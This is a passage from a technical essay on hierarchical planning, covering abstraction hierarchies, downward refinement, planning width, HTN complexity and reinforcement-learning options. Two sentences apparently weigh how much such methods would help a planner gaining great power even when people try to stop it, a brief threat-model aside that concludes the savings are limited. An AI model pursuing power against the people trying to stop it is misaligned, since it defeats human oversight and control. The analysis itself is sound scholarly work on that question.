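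Knoblock proved that hierarchies built this way have a property he calls *ordered monotonicity*, meaning that filling in an abstract plan never changes a condition the abstract plan has established. In his example, an architect designing a house should not have to change the layout of the rooms to place the electrical outlets. Ordered monotonicity doesn't guarantee that the plan can be filled in, so the planner may still have to return to a higher level.

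ALPINE's results also depend on how the puzzle is described. Holte and colleagues point out that it finds useful abstractions for some descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi but none for others, including one that uses a single general action for moving any disk, even though the legal moves are the same. ALPINE therefore builds the hierarchy automatically, but part of the difficulty remains in choosing a description that lets ALPINE find one.

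The saving also varies with the search method. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi* (Knoblock, 1990), abstraction exponentially reduced the work of breadth-first search, which explores the whole space. The reduction was smaller for depth-first search, which follows one line of moves and backs up when it gets stuck, and it depended on how much backtracking the problem required. Abstraction saves less when a search can find a solution after exploring only a small part of the space.

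Subgoals save a breadth-first search less work if the search remembers the arrangements it has reached. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, and the rules fix the order on each peg, so n disks have only 3^n arrangements. With ten disks, there are 59,049 arrangements and the solution takes 1,023 moves, a ratio of about 58 arrangements per move. With 20 disks, the ratio is about 3,300. It grows exponentially with the number of disks, but for ten disks it is tiny compared with the number of possible sequences of 1,023 moves.

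No hierarchy can reduce the number of moves the Tower of Hanoi requires. Before the largest of n disks can move, the other n − 1 must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must move again, onto the largest disk. The shortest solution therefore has T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 moves, and since T(1) = 1, T(n) = 2^n − 1. Search that is linear in the length of the solution is therefore still exponential in the number of disks.

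The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 64 disks has about 1.8 × 10^19 moves. A planner that fills in only the first step at each level can find its first move after 64 small decisions and leave the rest until it needs them. Carrying out the whole plan would still take about 585 billion years at one move per second.

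## When an abstract plan cannot be filled in

The four-step plan for the shop fails if every lease on offer forbids cooking. The shopkeeper then has to change the abstract plan, perhaps by choosing another city. Knoblock's reduction from exponential to linear search rules this out by assuming what Bacchus and Yang call the *downward refinement property*: if a problem has a solution, the planner can fill in every abstract solution without changing the abstract plan.

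The definition depends on what counts as filling in an abstract plan. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang require that if we ignore the low-level conditions again and remove the actions that no longer serve a purpose, the detailed plan reduces to the original abstract plan. Without this requirement, a planner could ignore its abstract plan, solve the problem from scratch and call the result a refinement, and the abstract plan would have saved no work. The plan for fetching a box meets the requirement, because opening a door serves no purpose once doors are ignored, and removing the door-opening actions leaves only the route.

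They also give a way to check whether a hierarchy has the property. For any two actions that could follow each other in an abstract plan, the program looks for a short sequence of detailed actions that connects them without disturbing the higher levels. If it finds one for every such pair, the property holds. The computation needed grows exponentially with the length of these sequences, so the program tries only short ones and can miss the property in a hierarchy that has it.

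### How quickly failures add up

Suppose an abstract plan has k steps, and the planner can fill in each one with probability p, independently of the others. If any failure forces it to draw up a new abstract plan, each plan works with probability p^k, and the planner needs 1/p^k tries on average:

| Chance of filling in each step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | about 1 million | 1.3 × 10^30 |
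| 0.9 | 1.5 | 8 | 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of steps, so long abstract plans are practical only if each step is very reliable.

But most of these tries repeat work that already succeeded. If the shopkeeper can keep her licence and look only for another lease, then at p = 0.5 each step takes an average of two tries, and twenty steps take an average of 40 instead of about a million. The exponential growth comes from discarding steps that worked, which a planner has to do when changing one step invalidates the others.

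### Backtracking between levels

Bacchus and Yang's model lies between these two extremes. The planner works down through the levels and has B ways to fill in its current plan at each one. It can fill in each resulting plan at the next level with probability p, whereas in the simple model p was the chance of filling in a single step. At a dead end, the planner goes back up only as far as the last level with an untried alternative, and keeps the plan above that point.

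If p = 1, the downward refinement property holds and the search is linear in the length of the solution, as Knoblock found. Bacchus and Yang also get linear search when p is below 1/B, because most wrong choices fail within a level or two. When p is between 1/B and 1, the work is multiplied by a factor that grows like (pB)^n, where n is the number of levels. Since B is usually large, they expect most hierarchies with p < 1 to fall in this range. They did the analysis because their experiments had shown that abstraction made planners faster only when most abstract plans could be filled in, and sometimes made them slower.

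Without failures, the earlier 4,096-step plan, with six levels and four-step searches, needs 1,365 searches. With B = 10 and p = 0.5, Bacchus and Yang's formula gives about 840,000, over 600 times as many, but a computer that checks a billion sequences per second would still finish in about eight seconds. The number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the plan's length, so if the number of searches is exponential in the number of levels, it is polynomial in the length. In this example, it grows roughly with the length to the power 2.2.

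The formula seems to overestimate the number of searches if failures are independent, because it assumes that the planner can fill in half of all dead ends at the next level and must then explore everything below them. With ten independent alternatives at each level, a plan that can be filled in at the next level almost always leads to a solution, so the planner would detect nearly all dead ends immediately. It would need about two tries per level, for a total of about 2,700 searches.

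The larger number applies when the planner discovers the flaw late. Suppose the robot's route passes through a door it can't open, and the planner decides how to carry the box before checking the doors. The planner may then try every way of carrying the box along that route before giving up on the route. Bacchus and Yang found that planners generally search less if failures are more likely at the higher levels than at the lower ones, because they then discover most bad plans before doing much work on them.

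Both calculations assume that p stays the same however long the plan is, which may be optimistic. If a plan has 1,024 steps at the level above the primitive actions, and each step has an independent 1% chance of failing beyond repair, the chance of filling in the whole plan is about 3 in 100,000.

### Building hierarchies that fail less often

The ordered monotonicity of Knoblock's ALPINE hierarchies doesn't guarantee that the planner can fill in an abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang point out that in other respects it is stricter than the downward refinement property, because it restricts every possible refinement and protects even high-level conditions that the abstract plan doesn't use. Many problems have no multi-level hierarchy that satisfies it.

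Fink, in *Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies*, also found that ALPINE often produced too few levels. One of his remedies separates an action's main effects from its side effects, and the planner chooses an action only for its main effects. It may boil water to get a hot drink, for example, but never to heat the room. The conditions then have fewer ways to affect one another, so the program can put more of them on separate levels.

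Bacchus and Yang's program, Highpoint, starts from ALPINE's analysis and estimates how often a planner could fill in plans under different orderings of the levels. It samples pairs of actions that could follow each other and runs a planner to connect them within a time limit. In a domain where the robot couldn't open some of the doors, Highpoint moved doors up the hierarchy to just below the locations of the boxes, so that the planner checked the doors before it worked out how to carry anything. If the estimated chance of filling in a plan is below a threshold under either ordering, Highpoint merges the two levels.

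Bacchus and Yang report that Highpoint's hierarchies could be significantly better than ALPINE's. When the robot could open every door, the two programs built the same hierarchy, and Highpoint's sampling only added computation. Sampling is worthwhile mainly when the planner will solve many problems in the same domain.

### When filling in the plan makes it much longer

The downward refinement property guarantees that a planner can complete its abstract plan, but the result can be far longer than necessary. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, constructed a problem that shows this. The problem consists of a stack of switch pairs. The planner can flip a left switch only when both switches in the pair below are on, and a right switch only when both are off. It can flip the switches in the bottom pair at any time. All the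 switches start off, and the goal is to have both switches in the top pair on.

The planner should turn on the top right switch first, while everything below is still off. Then it turns on the pair below in the same way, and finally the top left switch. It flips each switch once, so n switches take n steps.

Now suppose the hierarchy treats the left switch of each pair as more important than the right. The planner deals with the top left switch first, which requires turning on the pair below. It then adds the top right switch as a detail, which requires turning that pair off again. Turning the pair on and turning it off each require switching the next pair down on and then off, and so on to the bottom. If L(n) is the number of steps for n switches, then L(n) = 2L(n − 2) + 2 with L(2) = 2, so L(n) = 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2. With 40 switches, the planner takes more than two million steps instead of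 40.

The planner never has to revise its abstract plan, because both hierarchies satisfy the downward refinement property. But Knoblock also assumed that the planner's solution is at most a constant factor longer than the shortest one, and that assumption fails here. ALPINE chooses between the two hierarchies arbitrarily. Highpoint wouldn't help with the choice, because it would estimate the chance of filling in a plan as 1 in both. Bäckström and Jonsson also proved that choosing the best of the orderings ALPINE allows is NP-hard in general, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a choice within a constant factor of the best unless P = NP.

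A planner without a hierarchy can solve the switch problem in polynomial time if it reuses actions already in its plan before adding new ones. The problem is artificial, but Bäckström and Jonsson consider it no less realistic than the Tower of Hanoi. They still regard abstraction as a powerful tool, but they object to the assumption that it never does much harm.

### Subgoals that interfere

The best-known example of interfering subgoals is the *Sussman anomaly*, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. If the planner works on getting A onto B first, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off again to move B. If it works on getting B onto C first, the quickest way is to put B straight onto C while C is still on A. A is then under both other blocks,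 so the planner has to take B off again to reach it.

The shortest plan puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. A planner that works on one subgoal at a time misses this plan because the quickest way to reach either subgoal makes the other harder.

Korf called subgoals *serialisable* if the planner can achieve them in some order without undoing earlier ones. He knew of no method that could do this for the Rubik's Cube. In the Sussman anomaly, adding "C on the table" as the first subgoal lets the planner achieve each subgoal in one move without undoing any. The difficulty therefore depends on the choice of subgoals as well as on the blocks.

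Bacchus and Yang calculated that when subgoals interact so strongly that the planner has to solve several together, j searches of k steps each can grow from j × b^k sequences in total to b^(jk). With ten choices per step, two separate four-step searches cover 20,000 sequences, while a joint search covers 100 million. If four such searches interact, the planner must again search the original 10^16 sequences. Hierarchical planning would save just as little computation on a plan for gaining power if most of the plan's steps interacted this strongly.

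### Width and policy sketches

Lipovetzky and Geffner use *width* to define precisely when a subgoal is easy. IW(k), the search described earlier, keeps a state only if it makes some combination of at most k facts true for the first time. A problem has width k or less if such combinations can guide the search along a shortest plan.

*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) defines width using a set of stepping stones, each a combination of facts. At least one stepping stone must be true at the start. Every shortest plan for a stepping stone must either be a shortest plan for the whole problem or become a shortest plan for another stepping stone when one action is added. The width is the number of facts in the largest stepping stone, using the set that makes this number smallest. Problems that can be solved in at most one action have width 0.

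Clearing a buried block has width 1 because each stepping stone is a single fact. First the gripper holds the top block, then that block is on the table, then the gripper holds the next block, and so on. Putting one block on another generally has width 2 because the planner may have to clear both. While it removes the blocks above the second, it has to keep track of the first already being clear, so each stepping stone needs two facts.

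If the description contains N possible facts and the width is k, IW(k) finds a shortest plan and expands at most N^k states. With 100 facts and a width of 2, that is at most 10,000 states. For a fixed width, the work is polynomial in N. But width has no fixed limit across blocks world problems, since a goal can specify the positions of any number of blocks. The planner has to split goals that involve many blocks into parts of small width.

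A *policy sketch*, which Bonet and Geffner introduced in *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020), describes how to do this for a whole class of problems with a short list of rules about which changes to aim for next. For the blocks world, a single rule could be to increase the number of blocks that are in place, where a block counts as in place only if every block beneath it is too. Under this rule, putting A on B too early in the Sussman anomaly does not count as progress, and the planner has to start by putting C on the table.

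*On Policy Reuse* (2024) shows that such a sketch lets the planner solve every problem in the class in polynomial time, though not always with the shortest plan, if every subproblem has width at most k, for some fixed k, and the rules can't make the planner cycle. *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains* (2021) used hand-written sketches to solve many benchmark domains in low polynomial time, including some that a planner taking the goals one at a time could not solve. The planner still had to search for ways to reach each subgoal, but the problems were easy because people had already chosen the subgoals.

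Programs can also learn sketches. Drexler, Seipp and Geffner learned them from small examples, and later work has tested learned rules on much larger problems. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) trained a policy on five blocks-world problems with ten blocks each, then tested it on problems with 20 to 45 blocks. A policy is a sketch in which the next subgoal is always one action away. Where a learned policy had gaps, the paper treated it as a sketch and filled them with a search of width at most 2. This solved all the large test problems in every domain except Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, where it solved 41.7%.

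*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) trained policies to choose among states that a width-1 search could reach, so that they had to learn only the larger decisions. It also tried a coarser search that records the types of some objects instead of their identities. This search scales better to large problems but can miss solutions that the ordinary search would find. Width-1 searches also aren't always enough, because some width-2 goals can't be split into width-1 subgoals.

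Even measuring the width of a problem can be hard. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) reports that estimating the width remains hard when the only optimal plan is already known. A planner can avoid measuring the width by trying IW(1), then IW(2), and so on, but this quickly takes a lot of computation if the width is large.

### Committing to a step before filling it in

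A planner would waste less work if it could tell in advance which abstract plans it can complete. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe proposed a way to do this, *angelic semantics*, which describes each abstract step by the set of states the planner could reach by filling it in. An abstract plan works if at least one of the states it can reach satisfies the goal. The semantics is called angelic because the planner itself chooses how to fill in each step and can choose in its own favour, whereas an opponent would choose the worst outcome.

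Working out the exact set can be as hard as filling in the step, so the planner uses two approximations. The optimistic set contains every state the step can reach and perhaps some it can't. The pessimistic set contains only states the step can certainly reach, though it may leave some out. Applying these sets one step after another gives the planner three possible verdicts on a plan:

- If the pessimistic set for the whole plan contains a goal state, the plan works, and the planner can commit to it.
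- If even the optimistic set contains no goal state, the planner can discard the plan.
- Otherwise, it has to fill in some of the steps before it can decide.

Suppose the shopkeeper knows of one vacant shop whose owner will certainly rent to her and allow cooking. That lease belongs to the pessimistic set for "obtain a lease". If she also knows that this lease is enough to get the café licence, she can commit to both steps before arranging a viewing. If every landlord in the city forbids cooking, no lease in the optimistic set will get her the licence, and she can rule out the city without phoning anyone.

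After committing, the planner works backwards from a goal state. For each step, it chooses a starting state that the earlier steps can certainly reach. This fixes the start and end states of every step, so the planner can fill in the steps separately, and plans approved using the pessimistic sets satisfy the downward refinement property.

Wolfe's thesis, *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions such as reading a word or pressing a key. The thesis adds bounds on the cost of each abstract step, so the planner can also prove that one abstract plan is better than another. Its DASH-A* algorithm can be exponentially faster than earlier algorithms at finding the best plan the hierarchy allows, though a better plan may exist outside the hierarchy.

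All of this depends on good descriptions of the steps. If the optimistic set contains nearly everything and the pessimistic set nearly nothing, the planner can seldom tell whether an abstract plan will work without filling in the details.

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) proves a stronger guarantee for what it calls a *sound* abstraction, in which the abstract description matches what the detailed actions can do. The planner can fill in each step in any way, without looking ahead to the other steps, and still reach the goal. But an angelic planner must fill in each step in a way that suits the next. In the café example, "obtain a lease" is too coarse for a sound abstraction because some leases make the licence impossible. The step would have to be "obtain a lease that allows cooking", and the shopkeeper can specify that only if she already knows that leases may forbid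 cooking.

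## Hierarchical task networks

One way to give a planner domain knowledge is to write recipes, each of which lists the smaller tasks that make up a larger one. A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planner uses these recipes to break tasks down until only primitive actions remain. Earl Sacerdoti, who built ABSTRIPS, wrote an early HTN planner, NOAH, in 1975. Most practical planning systems of the next fifteen years or so used the same approach, but it had very little theory until Erol, Hendler and Nau defined it precisely and analysed its computational complexity in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (1994).

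### Tasks and methods

A *primitive task* is a primitive action. A *compound task*, such as "obtain premises", is an abstract step that the planner has to break down. In the usual formalism, as *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) explains, only primitive tasks have preconditions and effects, so a compound task is little more than a name.

A *method* describes one way to accomplish a compound task. A compound task can have several methods. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) defines a method by its task, the conditions under which it applies, and its subtasks. An *ordering constraint* requires one task to come before another, and a *task network* is a collection of tasks and their constraints.

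The planner starts with an initial state, an initial task network, and a list of actions and methods. A *solution* is a sequence of primitive actions that the planner can derive from the initial network using the methods. The sequence must obey the ordering constraints, and every action's preconditions must hold when it is executed.

### Planning a café

Suppose the shopkeeper gives a planner the task "open a café" and the following methods, with the subtasks in the order they must happen:

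- *Open a café:* obtain premises, obtain a licence, hire staff, buy stock.
- *Obtain premises by renting an empty shop:* phone the agent, view the shop, sign the lease.
- *Obtain premises by taking over a café:* phone the owner, agree a price, take over the lease.
- *Obtain a licence:* file the application, pass the inspection.
- *Hire staff:* advertise, interview.
- *Buy stock:* order supplies.

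Filing the application requires premises where cooking is allowed. The empty shop's lease forbids cooking, but the existing café's lease allows it.

A common algorithm, *progression*, deals with the tasks in the order in which the shopkeeper would carry them out. If the next task is primitive, the planner adds it to the plan and updates the state. If the next task is compound, the planner replaces it with the subtasks from one of its methods. When it gets stuck, it returns to its most recent choice that still has an untried alternative:

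1. The planner replaces "open a café" with its four subtasks.
2. It replaces "obtain premises" with the three actions for renting the empty shop, and adds them to the plan. In the planner's model, the shopkeeper now has a lease that forbids cooking.
3. It replaces "obtain a licence" with its two actions. It can't add "file the application", because the premises don't allow cooking, and there is no other method for getting a licence.
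4. It goes back to "obtain premises", removes the three actions from the plan and restores the earlier state. This time it uses the method for taking over a café.
5. It can now add the actions for getting the licence, hiring staff and buying stock, which completes a plan of eight actions.

The methods include eleven different actions, which could form about 214 million eight-action sequences. Only two of those sequences follow the methods, and the planner had to abandon one of them.

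The methods don't guarantee the downward refinement property, and the planner detected the problem with the lease only when it reached the licence. Whoever wrote the methods could have prevented this by making the renting method apply only if the lease allows cooking.

The methods could also leave the order of some subtasks open. If the shopkeeper can hire staff before or after getting the licence, the planner can put the interviews between the application and the inspection. This *interleaving* of subtasks can save time when the shopkeeper carries out the plan, but it makes HTN planning much harder in the worst case.

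### Performing a task and reaching a state

A classical planner has a goal such as "have a house", and any sequence of actions that achieves it is a solution. An HTN planner can instead have the task "build a house". Erol and colleagues point out that buying a house would satisfy the goal but not accomplish the task. Their other example is a round trip to New York. The traveller ends up where she started, so a goal that describes only the final state can't easily distinguish the trip from staying at home.

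Methods can also rule out plans that would reach the right state in an unwanted way. Suppose a traveller without a driving licence wants to get to New York. A classical planner might have her learn to drive first. An HTN planner won't generate this plan if the method for driving requires her to have a licence already and no method includes getting one.

This makes HTN planning strictly more expressive than classical planning. Suppose a removal firm wants all the plans that load some number of boxes onto a van and then unload the same number, and no others. In HTN planning, one method can load a box, repeat the whole task and then unload a box, while another ends the repetition. No classical planning problem has exactly these plans as its solutions, because it has a fixed number of true-or-false conditions and so can count only up to a fixed limit.

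Erol and colleagues translate any classical problem into an HTN problem with one compound task. Each action has a method that performs it and then repeats the compound task, and one further method stops. These methods can produce any sequence of actions, and a constraint requires the original goal to be true at the end.

### Why the general problem is undecidable

Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can determine, for every HTN problem, whether a solution exists. A planner that tries longer and longer decompositions will eventually find a solution if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't.

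In classical planning with finitely many states, a planner has to consider only plans of limited length, because if a plan visits the same state twice, the planner can remove everything in between and still reach the goal. An HTN problem without variables also has finitely many states, but an HTN planner can't always remove these loops, because the shorter plan may no longer follow the methods. For example, if the task is to make a round trip, removing the loop would remove the whole trip.

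The proof uses *context-free grammars*, which are sets of rules for building strings of letters. Methods represent the rules, compound tasks represent the symbols still to be replaced, and primitive actions represent the letters. The planner starts with one compound task for each of two grammars and may interleave their actions. Preconditions make the actions alternate between the grammars, so that each letter from the first is followed by the same letter from the second. A plan exists exactly when the two grammars can produce the same string, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of grammars.

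### Restrictions that make planning easier

Whether plan existence is decidable depends on how freely the planner can combine tasks. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists for *ground* problems, in which every action and method refers to particular objects rather than variables.

| Restriction or change | Effect on the planner | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | It can interleave the subtasks of different compound tasks | Undecidable |
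| Total ordering | It must finish each task before starting the next | EXPTIME-complete |
| Regular | Each network has at most one compound task, which comes last | PSPACE-complete |
| No ordering constraints | It can put the actions in any order that their preconditions allow | PSPACE-complete |
| Task insertion | It can add actions that no method calls for | Decidable with at most exponential memory |

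Total ordering puts HTN planning in EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the size of the description. It does so because the planner can make an exponentially large table showing which states each compound task can lead to from each starting state. Erol and colleagues proved that exponential time is enough, and *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) proved that totally ordered problems are as hard as any in EXPTIME. Allowing variables generally makes the worst case exponentially harder again.

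In a regular problem, the planner can apply all the primitive actions before it breaks down the remaining compound task. It never has to store many unfinished tasks, so the problem is no harder than classical planning.

*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011) shows why planning becomes decidable when the planner can add actions freely. If breaking down a task leads to the same task again, the planner can cut out the repetition and put back any actions it still needs, so it only has to check plans up to a certain length. In the café example, the planner could insert a request to the landlord to change the lease, even if no method mentions one. But it could also insert the driving lessons that the traveller's methods were meant to exclude.

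*Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems* (Tang and Bercher, 2026) studies two ways to relax the definition of a regular problem. One allows any initial task network, and the other allows a method to put its compound task first as well as last. Planning remains PSPACE-complete with either change alone but becomes undecidable with both, even if the planner starts with just two compound tasks. The paper also points out that Erol and colleagues defined "regular" more broadly than later researchers, allowing primitive actions on both sides of the compound task. Planning is PSPACE-complete under either definition.

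*I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* (Lauer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for problems without ordering constraints. Without these constraints, the methods determine only how many times each action occurs, which removes the alternation between fixed and free order that the grammar proof relies on. These problems can still express some sets of plans that classical planning can't. The paper also reports that planners in the latest International Planning Competition did clearly better on totally ordered problems than on partially ordered ones, so the theoretical difference seems to matter in practice.

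Limiting the number of compound tasks doesn't help much if task order remains free. Dekker and Behnke showed in 2024 that problems with at most one compound task in each network are decidable, but the time needed to solve them can grow like the Ackermann function, which eventually exceeds every tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^(2^n). *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks* (Zhang and Bercher, 2025) builds on this result. It shows that even a very simple kind of regular problem, with one compound task and two methods, remains PSPACE-complete if it also has a state goal. Without the goal it is NP-complete, because the planner can end the recursion immediately and has only the initial actions to arrange.

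Some cases are easier. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives polynomial-time algorithms for a natural class of networks that contain only primitive tasks, and identifies conditions under which such algorithms extend to networks with compound tasks.

### Where the speed comes from

Researchers introduced HTNs to make planning faster, yet HTN planning is harder than classical planning in the worst case. That worst case covers every set of methods anyone could write, including those that encode pairs of grammars. But the speed comes from the knowledge in methods written for a particular domain. Someone writing methods for a café, for example, chooses ones that lead quickly to a workable plan.

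Good methods can remove even the short searches that remain when a planner uses abstract levels. In the earlier example of a 4,096-step plan, a planner with six levels had to examine 13.7 million sequences. If the first method it tries for each compound task works and splits the task into four subtasks, the planner needs only 1,365 replacements.

Methods can also describe very long plans briefly. Alford and colleagues give a construction in which each compound task consists of two copies of the task one level below. Thirty such methods describe a plan of more than a billion actions, and the planner needs only 30 replacements to find the first action. A long horizon therefore need not require much planning if the plan is repetitive enough.

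Poor methods can make the planner fail on an easy problem. According to *Search complexities for HTN planning* (Alford, 2013), the best-known HTN planner, SHOP2, normally follows one line of decomposition as far as it can. Its user must order the methods so that every line eventually ends. Suppose the first method for "hire staff" is to interview another candidate and then repeat "hire staff", and the second is to make an offer. If there is always another candidate, the planner will add interviews forever.

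Alford also tested whether incomplete methods could help a classical planner. He translated them into ordinary planning actions for FF, an influential classical planner, and compared its performance with and without them on more than 3,500 problems from three domains:

- *Tower of Hanoi:* The methods told FF to alternate between moving the smallest disk clockwise and moving another disk, but not where to put the other disk. With 14 disks, FF was about 100 times faster with the methods.
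- *Blocks world:* The methods told FF to put a misplaced block either in its final position or on the table, but not which to choose. Without them, FF could handle only up to 25 blocks within the two-hour limit. With them, it could handle up to 85. At 25 blocks, it was about 16,000 times faster.
- *Office deliveries:* A robot had to deliver packages to different rooms. The method told FF to collect a package, deliver it and repeat, but not how to get from one room to another. FF was about 630 times faster with 90 rooms and 40 packages, and about 80 times faster with 40 rooms and 90 packages.

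These speedups probably overstate the benefit for an average problem, since Alford was asking about domains that are difficult for a classical planner. In the Tower of Hanoi, the methods also contain nearly the whole solution. The results for the blocks world and office deliveries are more informative, because FF still had important choices to make. They suggest that a planner can benefit from combining a few simple pieces of advice with its own search, even without a complete solution method.

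### Who writes the methods

In practical systems, domain experts usually write the methods. This suits many applications, including military planning and games, because people already know how to divide the work into tasks. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, 2025) describes the need for a complete set of methods as one of the most stringent requirements of HTN planning, and uses a language model to suggest methods where they are missing.

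Geier and Bercher quote the common criticism that an HTN planner responds less flexibly to situations the methods' author did not foresee. The café planner can't consider a market stall if no method includes one, however much computing time it has. Task insertion can fill such gaps, but the planner must then search for the extra actions without methods to guide it.

This limits what HTNs can show about the computational barrier. They show that a bounded planner can produce very long plans with little search when someone has supplied the right methods. A planner trying to gain great power would need methods that worked even when people tried to stop it, and the savings in planning computation don't account for the work of discovering those methods.

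## Options in reinforcement learning

The HTN planners described above assume that every action does what its description says. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, an action can have several outcomes, so a large step has to cover what the agent will do if something goes wrong on the way. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proposed a kind of large step that does this, which they called an *option*. It has three parts:

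- *Initiation set:* the states in which the agent may start the option.
- *Policy:* the rule for choosing actions while the option is running.
- *Termination condition:* for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

In one of their examples, a robot can start the option "open the door" only where there is a door. The policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option stops when the robot recognises that the door is open. For the shopkeeper, "view the premises" might start once she has an appointment. Its policy could be to take the train, or the bus if no trains are running. The option would stop when she has seen the shop or the agent has cancelled.

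A primitive action is an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can choose between primitive actions and longer options in the same way. Sutton and colleagues also allow an option's choices to depend on everything that has happened since it began. This makes time limits possible, such as giving up on a landlord who hasn't replied after 30 days.

### Options, macros and methods

A macro-operator, or macro, is a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose a robot has to move ten cells to the right, and each move works with probability 2/3. All ten moves in a macro will work only 1.7% of the time. With an option, the robot can check its position after each move and keep going until it arrives. The difference matters less if every action has only one outcome, because a macro can then produce the same actions as the option from any given starting state. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement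 Learning?* (2024) uses the word "skill" for both macros and options.

An HTN method lists subtasks that the planner may still have to break down, whereas an option needs no further planning once it starts, because its policy covers every state the agent can be in while the option runs. Methods also restrict which plans count as solutions, but adding options to the primitive actions doesn't rule out any plans.

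### Predicting what an option will do

To compare options, a planner has to predict the reward each one will bring and the state it will end in. It also has to predict how long each option will take, because discounting makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the agent starts an option in state s, and the option stops in state s′ after k steps. The return is then

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k V(s′),

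where V(s′) is the value of the state in which the option stops. Both k and s′ may be uncertain, so the planner takes the average. The average of the first k terms is the option's *reward model*, R(s, o).

For the last term, let P(s′, k) be the probability that the option stops in s′ after exactly k steps. The average of γ^k V(s′) is the sum of P(s′, k) γ^k V(s′) over all end states and durations. Since V(s′) doesn't depend on k, the planner can add up the durations for each end state beforehand:

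T(s, o, s′) = γP(s′, 1) + γ²P(s′, 2) + γ³P(s′, 3) + …

The *discounted transition model* T multiplies the probability that an option ends in a given state after k steps by γ^k, then sums over k. With γ = 0.9, an option that reaches a doorway after 10 steps half the time and 12 steps the other half has T = 0.5 × 0.9^10 + 0.5 × 0.9^12, or about 0.32. The agent is certain to reach the doorway, but the doorway's value counts for 32% as much at the start of the option as it does on arrival.

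The Bellman equation over options is then

V(s) = max over o of [R(s, o) + Σ T(s, o, s′)V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible end states, and the maximum covers only options that can start in s. With primitive actions alone, this reduces to the earlier rule that relates a state's value to the value of the next state. If the models are correct, the agent can expect to obtain the value it planned for.

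An agent can learn these models by running each option to the end many times and averaging the results. Sutton and colleagues give a faster method for options with a fixed action in each state. After every step, the agent updates its model of every option that would have chosen the action it just took, including options it has never run.

### Counting rounds in a corridor

*Value iteration* is a standard way to solve the Bellman equation. The planner starts with a guess for the value of every state. In each round, it recalculates all the values using those from the previous round.

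In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 40 and doorways at cells 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. It can move one cell left or right, and it receives a reward of 1 when it reaches cell 40, where the task ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and all values start at 0. After one round of updates with primitive actions, only cell 39 has the correct value. After two rounds, cell 38 does too, and each further round corrects the next cell to the left.

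Now replace the primitive actions with two options, "go to the next doorway on the right" and "go to the next doorway on the left". In the first round, every cell from 30 to 39 gets its correct value, because one option leads from each of them to the goal. The next round does the same for cells 20 to 29:

| Cell | Correct value | Rounds with primitive actions | Rounds with doorway options |
|---|---|---|---|
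| 39 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 20 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 30 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.016 | 40 | 4 |

Each round evaluates two choices in each of 40 cells, so the primitive actions take 3,200 evaluations and the options about 320, not counting the work of building the options. If the planner finds each option's policy by running value iteration inside its room, it needs about 200 evaluations per option, or 1,600 for all eight. The total of roughly 1,900 is still lower than 3,200, but building the options cancels most of the reduction. If the planner can use the fact that the four rooms are identical, it can build two options once and reuse them in every room, for a total of about 720.

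The corridor example also understates how efficient value iteration can be. A planner that updated the cells one at a time, starting next to the goal and working backwards, could find all the values in a single pass. In a large problem with uncertain outcomes, however, a good order is often hard to identify.

Sutton and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a grid of four rooms, where each move works with probability 2/3 and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions. They gave the planner two options in each room, one for each doorway, and accurate models of both. When the goal was in a doorway, the planner found an optimal policy for the whole grid in two rounds. With primitive actions, the region with accurate values spread by only one cell per round. The options also reduced the computation in each round, since the planner had two choices in each cell instead of four.

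When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the task, so the planner was also given the primitive actions. Accurate values spread one cell at a time until they reached a doorway, then room by room. By the fourth round, the values were close to correct everywhere.

### When longer steps speed up value iteration

Each round of value iteration multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, it takes 459 rounds to guarantee that the error falls to 1% of its starting size. If every option lasts at least ten steps, each round multiplies the error by at most γ^10, and 46 rounds are enough.

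Mann, Mannor and Precup (2015), in *Approximate Value Iteration with Temporally Extended Actions*, extended this result to problems with too many states to list. Their planner samples some of the states and fits a function to the estimated values. They found the same exponential gain from longer options, but the planner can only approach the best policy that the options allow, so poor options lead it to a poor policy sooner.

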